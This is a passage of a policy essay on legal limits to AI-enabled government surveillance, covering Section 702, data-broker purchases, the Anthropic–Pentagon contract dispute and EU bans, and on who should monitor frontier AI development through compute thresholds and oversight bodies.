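# Legal limits on AI-enabled surveillance and the question of who should monitor frontier AI development

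## What is being monitored and who does the monitoring

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and the law, "monitoring" can mean two things. The first is AI-enabled surveillance, in which a police force, an intelligence service or a company feeds records about a population into AI systems that do the sorting and reading human analysts once did. The legal question is how tightly to limit it. The second is monitoring AI development, which covers the firms that build the most capable systems, their suppliers, and sometimes the customers who use those systems. Much of the law for this does not exist yet, and people disagree about who, if anyone, should hold monitoring power, meaning the authority to demand information about AI development or its inputs and to act on what it reveals.

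A person can consistently want strict limits on surveillance and strong oversight of AI companies, or the reverse. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that such oversight would cover, asked for both the limits and the oversight in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, with a government power to block their release, and he wanted the law to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. He said he worried that neither governments nor companies can safely have AI entirely to themselves.

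### Why the two questions meet

AI's most direct effect on surveillance is to lower its cost. States watched their populations long before AI, but people had to read the files. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for surveillance at scale. In the United States, the government already holds or can buy much of the data. Guariglia (2026), in testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, listed social media posts, location records bought from data brokers (companies that gather and sell personal data) and communications obtained through telephone and internet companies. He said AI can turn all this into an intimate portrait of one person. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, made the same point about purchased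 records of movements, web browsing and associations, each harmless alone. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, extended it to the Americans' messages that agencies pick up under Section 702, which allows them to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) records that the title containing Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. All three men are parties to the dispute, and they describe what AI makes possible, which does not show that a particular agency has used it on everybody.

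Fear of AI, and of technology generally, encourages more surveillance. The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people. Since the threat of prison would not stop them, the state would have to watch everyone closely enough to catch them while they prepared.

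Bostrom sketched what this might look like and called it the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can demand an explanation or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculated that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring all of humanity would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. AI makes that price conceivable. Bostrom's argument is conditional, because he left open whether any such easy weapon lies ahead. He also acknowledged that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and declined to say whether its benefits would outweigh its risks.

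Bostrom's bomb made of glass and batteries remains hypothetical. The current worry is that AI models could give many more people expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In his June essay, Amodei treats the cyber risk as already here and the biological risk as possibly close behind. One response is to monitor a few narrow inputs instead of whole populations. For example, Bostrom suggested that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Most proposals for monitoring AI also focus on a few narrow inputs, and part of their appeal is the prospect of protection without making everyone wear a surveillance tag.

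But records about inputs are also records about the people who rented the chips, typed the question or ordered the DNA, and a body entitled to see those records could use them for purposes other than safety. The same institution may even be responsible for both AI oversight and surveillance. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that President Trump had named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that month to run a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will assess the risks and opportunities of AI. The appointment puts the official who oversees the country's intelligence agencies in charge of its main new review of AI, though it is not evidence of misuse.

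### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

The AI models discussed here are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the outputs. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question or write a program. Training takes weeks or months, and people then run the model for as long as it is useful.

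Both activities use computing power, or compute. It is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares compute to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A confusingly similar unit, FLOP/s, measures how many operations a machine performs each second. Most legal rules about training use the total number of operations rather than the speed.

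California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for about 3,200 years to reach that figure, while 20,000 such chips working together would need about two months. A training run of that size therefore takes a warehouse full of specialised equipment and a great deal of electricity, so governments might hope to find one.

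A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators would rather regulate what a model can do, but they cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and a developer can estimate training compute beforehand. Training compute also tracks capability tolerably well. The official explanation of the European Union's AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, calls it one of the relevant approximations for capability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first such threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The EU's threshold is still in force. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings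 extra duties. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

These figures are attempts to define "frontier AI", which usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition and that some people regard the term as hype. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies accepted a relative definition, under which a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Unlike a fixed number, this standard moves as the technology advances.

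The gap between them is already wide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Sexton, writing in May 2026, counted seven frontier models in the world. So unless somebody raises it, a threshold meant for the few leading models will soon cover many less advanced ones. The threshold can also miss highly capable specialised models. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A specialised model with dangerous abilities might need just as little computation.

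The European Commission can change the threshold itself, and it can designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology must instead recommend updates to the state legislature every year from January 2027.

People who support "compute thresholds" may want very different amounts of monitoring, because proposals vary as much in what happens above the threshold as in where they set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international agreements, separates thresholds that would prohibit a training run from those that would only require a licence or monitoring. In the proposals it compares, prohibitions start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have an international authority monitor every run above 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of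 California's threshold, and allow those runs to use only approved techniques.

Existing thresholds share two gaps. First, *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the regimes that count training compute and found none that imposes a duty on running a model, although both helpful and harmful uses require running it. Second, developers report their own compute figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent technical way to check whether a company reported its compute accurately, or reported a training run at all.

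### Four steps in any monitoring system

Monitoring a person or a data centre involves four steps: collecting information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and enforcing the decision. In Bostrom's Panopticon, a neck tag collects the information, software analyses it, an officer decides what to do, and the police enforce the decision, all on behalf of one state. The fall in cost that worries critics of surveillance is mostly in analysis, since agencies had large stores of data well before they had software that could read them.

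Different bodies can collect information, analyse it and enforce the rules, as they do under California's SB 53. A frontier developer that discovers a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The office reviews the report. The Attorney General enforces the law's civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains, and decides whether to seek one against a company that breaks the law.

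This division limits the state's access to the company's files, but it also leaves the emergency office largely dependent on what the company notices and chooses to disclose, although employees and members of the public can send reports too. The office or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Who monitors AI in California therefore depends on the step in the process, as it does in most of the proposals now in circulation.

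### What proposals would watch, and who would do it

Monitoring proposals focus on three things, and those for compute are the most developed. Heim and colleagues argue that compute suits monitoring because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, the chips' output is easy to measure, and very few companies make them. Their suggestions include know-your-customer checks, which require sellers of computing power to establish who is buying and, for some purchases, why.

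Model access is the ability to use a finished model. Most people reach the strongest models over the internet, through the developer's computers, so the developer can see requests and refuse customers. Sexton reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so good at finding security flaws. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

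Biological supplies come last in the chain. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs the materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. This check, called sequence screening, works the same way whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a textbook.

These kinds of monitoring reveal very different amounts about individuals. The operator of a data centre typically knows how many chips a customer uses, what kind they are and when they are used. Heim and colleagues think that checks limited to very large purchasers would have almost no effect on ordinary consumers' privacy. A log of what people ask a chatbot is far more revealing. DNA orders probably fall somewhere in between, since they identify a fairly small number of laboratories and what those laboratories are working on.

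One candidate to hold the power is the executive branch and its security agencies, which have experience with secrets and hostile states. The Super Intelligence Force falls into this category, as does, more loosely, the voluntary testing of some models by a unit of the US Commerce Department. Another candidate is a regulator that a legislature creates for the purpose. Amodei would model it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft, though he would also accept government-authorised private testers.

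Companies could monitor their own AI development and have auditors check their work. The White House chose roughly this approach in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an accord in which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia accepted internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. That same month, California created a system for certifying independent AI evaluators.

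An international body could monitor frontier AI development for many countries at once. The most commonly cited precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names in its title. IAEA inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

The remaining option is for nobody to monitor frontier AI development. US federal law was close to this position when Sexton wrote in May 2026, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Such inaction can be an accident of politics or a deliberate choice. Even Heim and colleagues, who set out the case for governing compute, add that "some things are better ungoverned".

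## The case for strict legal limits on surveillance by AI

American surveillance law mostly controls how the government obtains information. Far fewer rules cover what an agency may do with records it already has, because for a long time it could do little with most of them except store them and look up a name. Supporters of new laws think AI has made this gap the main problem. They include the civil liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Brennan Center for Justice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, have written a bill together. Dario Amodei, whose company has sold AI to the military, wants many of the same limits.

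### What the shortage of analysts prevented

Guariglia told Congress that many protections "relied on the high cost of surveillance". Following one person took a lot of work, and nobody could reconstruct where that person had been the year before. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older judicial remark that long-term tracking was once "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

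The US Army's domestic spying during the Vietnam War shows roughly how many agents surveillance required before AI. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, some 1,500 agents monitored civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and the Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. That is about 67 files per agent. At that rate, files on 300 million people would take 4.5 million agents.

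A rough calculation shows how language models change this. Suppose an agency already holds the messages, posts and web searches of 300 million people and wants to read all of them every day. Assume that:

- each person produces 2,000 words a day;
- an analyst reads 250 words a minute for eight hours, works 230 days a year and costs $100,000 a year;
- a small language model costs 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written, a token being about three-quarters of a word (companies were already selling small models at roughly this price in 2025);
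- the model writes a note of 100 tokens on each person each day.

The population then produces 600 billion words a day, and one analyst can read 120,000. The agency would need five million analysts working every day of the year, so it would have to employ nearly eight million people, at about $790 billion a year in wages. The model would do the reading for $80,000 a day and the writing for $12,000, or about $34 million a year. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be $3.4 billion a year.

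The calculation leaves out mistakes and the cost of acquiring and storing the data. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, 300,000 innocent people would need checking daily. At half an hour each, that would take about 30,000 staff and $3 billion a year, nearly ninety times the cost of the reading. So surveillance would still need expensive human labour, but for checking flags, which an agency could skip to save money. Guariglia's other main worry is this "rubber-stamping" of a machine's conclusions. Just Security adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. The person flagged might then end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

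The evidence of actual use does not show that any agency reads everybody's messages. ARI's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement is acquiring services that can scan social media for negative posts about the agency and profile the people who wrote them. Guariglia points to American police centres whose AI platforms sometimes combine hundreds of sources. These examples concern particular groups and places, but extending such surveillance would now cost little, and the advocates want limits in place before anyone tries to extend it.

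### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is central to the argument because it puts the contents of Americans' private messages into government databases without a warrant. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court reviews the government's procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what it collects. It does not approve individual targets.

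Analysts choose the targets. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, a target must be a foreigner whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to be a source of foreign intelligence. If the analyst cannot tell whether the person is American, the National Security Agency (NSA) presumes the person is not. The government then compels American companies such as Google to hand over the target's stored messages, and the NSA copies traffic as it crosses the main cables of the internet. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

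Americans' messages enter the database when foreign targets correspond with them. If a target in Berlin emails a cousin in Ohio, the agency gets both sides of the exchange. This is usually called "incidental" collection because the Americans are not the targets, though the quantity may be large. Agencies must delete irrelevant information about Americans when they find it, but it stays in the database until then. They generally mask Americans' names before passing reports on.

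The last step is the search, or query. Anyone who searches the raw data needs a foreign-intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad and a written justification based on facts. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can also search for evidence of a crime in a few situations. Before FBI staff search for a particular American, such as by name or email address, they need approval from an FBI lawyer but not from a judge. The Justice Department reviews the search within 180 days. The FBI counted 7,413 such searches in 2025, compared with 119,383 in 2022. The reformers' central demand is a warrant requirement at this step, partly because of the FBI's record of improper searches.

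### Searching without a name

Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, told Ball (2026), in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*, that AI could make this rule largely irrelevant. The special protection for Americans applies when somebody searches for an American. An AI model could instead analyse the entire database, including every American's messages in it, and the administration could claim that the protection didn't apply because it had never searched for an American.

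Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, imagines an agent typing a prompt that requests every communication more likely than not to contain evidence related to terrorism. The group suspects that nobody would log or justify the prompt as a query.

The surveillance court's rulings suggest that this goes too far. In 2023 the court let the NSA exclude automated "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes labelling or organising messages by machine, but it ends when the machine shows information to a person or uses it for an investigation. The court gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement, which it treated as a real intrusion. In 2024 it approved a CIA system that mines data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst makes a proper query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that, under these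 rulings, human analysts must still start and justify every search.

A model that produced a list of suspicious people for an analyst would therefore be carrying out a query, and somebody would need a foreign-intelligence reason for it. But Goitein's narrower point still holds, because the extra FBI checks apply to searches for Americans, and a prompt about "anyone who sympathises with this group" names nobody. The rulings also allow a machine to sort and label every American's messages in advance, so that results are ready when an analyst asks for them. The public versions of the rulings are heavily redacted, so it is hard to know how the systems behave.

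Software has already allowed officials to get around surveillance rules. ARI reports that, within months of the 2024 reform, Justice Department reviewers found FBI staff using an "advanced filter function" that bypassed the new safeguards. The FBI stopped using it, but the *New York Times* later reported that the bureau had built another tool that did the same thing.

### An expired law that still operates

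Section 702 lapsed in June for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008, but collection continued. The transition rules keep existing court orders in force until they expire, and the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March, so the companies must keep complying until March 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally have to return to the older part of FISA and seek a separate order for each target, showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

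Supporters of the programme regard that as a serious loss. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) says Section 702 contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the programme. More than 25 civil society groups, including EFF, wrote to oppose adding it to the annual defence bill without a proper debate.

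The timing of the renewal matters because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that members who favour the programme wanted to use the defence bill to renew it before then, although the new majority would probably reform the law. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees also wanted an early renewal. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

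Ball reported that by 9 December the White House and Republican leaders wanted to put the renewal into a large package with defence and government funding. Congress had not yet passed it. Goitein warned that even a short extension would let surveillance continue long after the extension ended, because the court can issue a new one-year certification just before it runs out. A six-month extension could therefore allow eighteen months of surveillance. The reformers would also lose their leverage, since congressional leaders rarely allow a vote on surveillance unless a power is about to expire.

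Baratta reported in the spring that the court, in its March opinion, had found serious problems with the tools agencies use to handle Americans' communications. The government had still not published the opinion in early December, so Congress may be deciding without it.

### Buying location data

A warrant rule for Section 702 would not stop agencies from buying information. ARI traces this gap to the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which bars phone, email and cloud companies from giving customers' data to the government without legal process. The act does not stop them from giving some of that data to private buyers, and it does not cover many of the apps that now collect people's locations, purchases and health details. Data brokers can gather this data and sell it to agencies.

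The US Defense Department acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much. According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history.

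Language models can link these records even without the shared name or phone number that older software relied on. Just Security cites studies in which models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred political views from text that never mentioned those views. An analyst could therefore search the data for people who hold a particular opinion.

Constitutional protection against surveillance has expanded, though perhaps not enough to matter for surveillance by AI. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but courts traditionally held that it did not cover information a customer gave to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception. It held that police needed a warrant to obtain a week of a suspect's location records from his phone company, because the records revealed so much and a person can hardly live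 without a phone.

*Chatrie*, which the Court decided on 29 June 2026, concerned a much shorter period. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. The government argued that collecting two hours of data was not a search, and that Okello Chatrie had chosen to switch on the feature that recorded his movements. Six justices rejected these arguments and three dissented. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that even a brief record can expose a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary features of a phone. She left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

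Police in *Chatrie* had demanded the data, however, and agencies say that buying it is different. ARI quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency as saying that it does "not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for commercial data. This has some logic, since brokers sell voluntarily and a private company could buy the same records. But Kagan's reasoning rests on the privacy a phone's owner can expect, and the owner is equally exposed whether police buy the data or get it with a warrant. A court could extend *Chatrie* to purchases on that ground. For now, an agency that needs a warrant to get two hours of location history from Google can argue that it needs none to buy a year of it from a broker.

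### What the American bills would require

Lee and Wyden introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act in March 2026. It is a compromise with supporters of Section 702, because it would renew the programme until April 2030. According to the summary from Senator Lee's office, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), an agency could still search the database for an American, but would need a warrant or an order from the surveillance court before reading any messages it found. The requirement has exceptions for emergencies, consent and defence against cyberattacks. The agency could also view metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, without a warrant.

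The bill does address Goitein's scenario. It defines a query as the use of any terms to retrieve information, "whether manually or by automated means", and its protections cover any query meant to retrieve information about Americans, even if it names none of them. The agency would have to record which employee caused an automated search. A request for "Americans who sympathise with this group" would clearly need a warrant before anyone read their messages. It is less clear whether a request for sympathisers in general would need one if the results included some Americans, and the agency would have a strong incentive to phrase it that way.

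The bill would forbid federal law enforcement from buying Americans' personal data and would place similar limits on the intelligence agencies. The most important exception covers large datasets from which an agency cannot reasonably remove Americans' data, provided it has first tried all reasonable means of doing so. Many commercial datasets mix everyone's data together, so much would depend on how strictly that condition was enforced. The bill would also require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before compelling companies to hand over web searches, including questions to AI assistants and the assistants' answers.

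The Surveillance Accountability Act, from the Republican representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert, is broader. According to Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches*, the government would need a warrant for personal data held by banks, internet companies, cloud services or data brokers. A company's terms of service could not waive that right unless the customer had knowingly and explicitly agreed. The bill would also restrict the warrantless use of facial recognition and of cameras that read number plates, and people could sue federal employees who violated their rights.

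The bill also defines a search unusually broadly, to include analysing data about a person's life as well as acquiring it. Analysis is the stage at which AI has made the greatest difference. The broad definition could also make routine police work slow and legally risky, and the bill's sponsors have tried to reduce that danger with exceptions for emergencies, consent and public information.

Neither bill has become law, though limits on buying data have come close. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. In May 2026 a House committee approved a similar restriction by 32 votes to 25. Baratta noted that twelve Democrats who supported it had voted in April for a three-year extension of Section 702 with minimal reforms. Some members evidently oppose one kind of warrantless access while accepting the other, and intelligence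 supporters have worked to keep data purchases and Section 702 separate.

### The European bans

The European Union has gone further in one respect, because Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI even with a warrant. Since February 2025, the law has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. It also bans using biometric data, such as faces, to deduce people's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, and social scoring that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in unrelated settings. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

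The most contested ban concerns live facial recognition by police in public places, and it has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing this. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start immediately and request approval within 24 hours. Using facial recognition on recorded video falls under separate, looser rules.

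The Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service ran a model over its whole database of intercepted messages, Article 5 would not apply, and only other national and European law could stop it. The European bans are strongest against police forces, employers and companies, but the American dispute is mainly about intelligence agencies, so Article 5 offers little as a model for resolving it.

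### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the limits of a contract

If the law permits too much surveillance, a company that supplies AI could refuse to allow it, as Anthropic tried to do. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and other AI companies, and Anthropic's model Claude went into use on classified systems. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "any lawful use".

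People briefed on the negotiations told the *New York Times*, in an account ARI quotes, that the Pentagon's chief technology officer wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February 2026, arguing that such surveillance, if legal, was legal only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. He also said that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use emergency production powers to force it to drop the restrictions.

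The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, a measure designed for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the President's order and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, based on a different statute, while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to the company's financial losses.

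These early rulings dealt with whether the government could punish Anthropic. Neither gave the company a right to sell Claude on its own terms, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

The Pentagon has a serious case against further restrictions, which its technology chief called unnecessary because the law and the department's own policies already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. The underlying concern is who has the authority to set limits, since voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A supplier that can forbid one lawful operation might forbid another, perhaps in the middle of a war, and a different supplier might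 have worse reasons. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies.

But the word "lawful" resolves very little when the disagreement is over what the law allows. Just Security points out that the government does not count purchases from data brokers, or foreign intelligence programmes that sweep in Americans' messages, as mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI has said that its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but if the government's definition applies, that ban might not cover the purchased data. Outsiders cannot reliably check, because the work takes place on classified networks.

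Anthropic's experience suggests that a contract cannot reliably replace a law. Its restriction bound only one supplier, for as long as the Pentagon tolerated it, and within three months the Pentagon had eight alternatives. Anthropic's refusal did make the gap in the law public. Guariglia concludes that Congress must step in when companies want limits and the military tries to override them. The Pentagon's own argument also supports legislation, because an elected government decides what is lawful by passing statutes. The department's internal policies are a weaker protection than a statute. On 5 June Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 rules on AI in national security and replaced them with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but gives no details of how agencies should ensure it.

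## The case for keeping broad surveillance powers

The intelligence agencies want Congress to renew Section 702 without requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises the much broader question of whether technology could one day make it necessary to watch everybody. Evidence that Section 702 works barely supports Bostrom's hypothesis, and his reasoning adds little to the agencies' case.

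### The agencies' case against a warrant

Officials say the country cannot safely do without Section 702. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security", and President Trump crediting it with helping the military in Venezuela and Iran. Both Trump and Tulsi Gabbard once opposed the programme. PBS's *Trump urges extending FISA program as some lawmakers push for privacy protections* reports that Gabbard sponsored a bill to repeal it while in Congress but supported it as Director of National Intelligence, partly because of protections added in the meantime.

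In one of the best-known successes, in 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email account of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask urgently about making explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. The case is good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages but much weaker evidence for the disputed searches, because analysts found Zazi by watching a foreign target, before they knew of any American to search for.

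The agencies argue that searching the database takes nothing new from anyone. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, since the government already has the messages and obtained them lawfully. But Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* cites a 2019 appeals court opinion and a December 2024 ruling in the same case that support a warrant requirement. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), the district judge in the 2024 ruling relied on a Supreme Court decision that police who lawfully seize a mobile phone still need a warrant to look through it.

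The practical objection to requiring a warrant is that an agent may be unable to get one early in an investigation. Suppose an agent finds an American's email address among a suspected terrorist's contacts. The American could be an accomplice or an intended victim, and a quick search might show which. To get a warrant, the agent would normally need probable cause to think the American was involved, which the search was meant to establish. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that warrant requirements would make intelligence collection "more difficult, if not impossible".

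Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that an agent with good reason to suspect an American could likely show probable cause, and that the Lee-Wyden bill has an exception for emergencies. These points address the risk of delay better than the problem of early suspicion, when an agent may not yet have enough evidence to show probable cause. The bill's consent exception would help when the American is a victim, if the agency is willing to reveal its interest and ask.

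Workload is now a weak objection to requiring approval for searches. The FBI ran only about 20 searches for Americans a day in 2025, and the Lee-Wyden bill would require approval only when an agent wanted to read the results. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports an even lower count for 2024, at 5,518, about 95 per cent below the 2022 figure. Perhaps most of the earlier searches were unnecessary, or perhaps agents now avoid useful ones. CyberScoop (2026) found that supporters and critics of the programme disagreed about how to interpret the numbers.

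### What the oversight board found in 2023

The most useful public assessment of Section 702 comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog whose members can read classified material about the programme. In September 2023 all five members wanted Congress to renew Section 702, but they split three to two over whether a court should approve searches of the collected data for information about Americans.

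The majority were chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. According to Lawfare, they concluded that the programme made the United States safer but carried serious privacy risks. In extracts published by the Brennan Center, the majority blamed the worst of these risks on searches for Americans, including "batch" searches that run many terms at once. The FBI had made nearly five million such searches for Americans from 2019 to 2022, but the Board received "little justification" for their relative value, and the government had not shown that they were nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. Franklin wrote separately that officials' warnings about the damage from court approval "ring hollow" because the officials struggled to give examples.

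The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, called the court-approval proposal "contrary to the evidence and unmoored from the law", CyberScoop reported. They thought the majority's recommendations would make the programme significantly less effective against terrorism, espionage and attacks on infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2023). They blamed the FBI's abuses more on its organisation and culture, and wanted to change both and introduce new rules on revealing Americans' names in intelligence reports.

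The majority did not prove that the searches are useless. One search that stops a major attack could justify thousands that find nothing. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the shortage of examples, because the government could have shown the Board classified ones.

Franklin wanted a judge to require probable cause, but the majority's main recommendation used a lower standard that would meet part of the agencies' objection. A search would need to be "reasonably likely" to produce relevant information, and the agent with an email address from a terrorist's contacts might well meet that standard. The disagreement over early searches therefore depends heavily on which standard a judge would apply, as well as on whether a judge is involved.

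PCLOB's 2026 report was more favorable to the agencies. The Board called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and judged that the 2024 reforms had so far improved Americans' privacy, but acknowledged that it was too early for a full evaluation. By then Williams, one of the 2023 dissenters, was the only member left. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who said the Board was meant to have several members and be independent, and that "this is neither". The report is better read as an update of the 2023 dissent than as a reversal of the majority's findings.

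### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this by three features:

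- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
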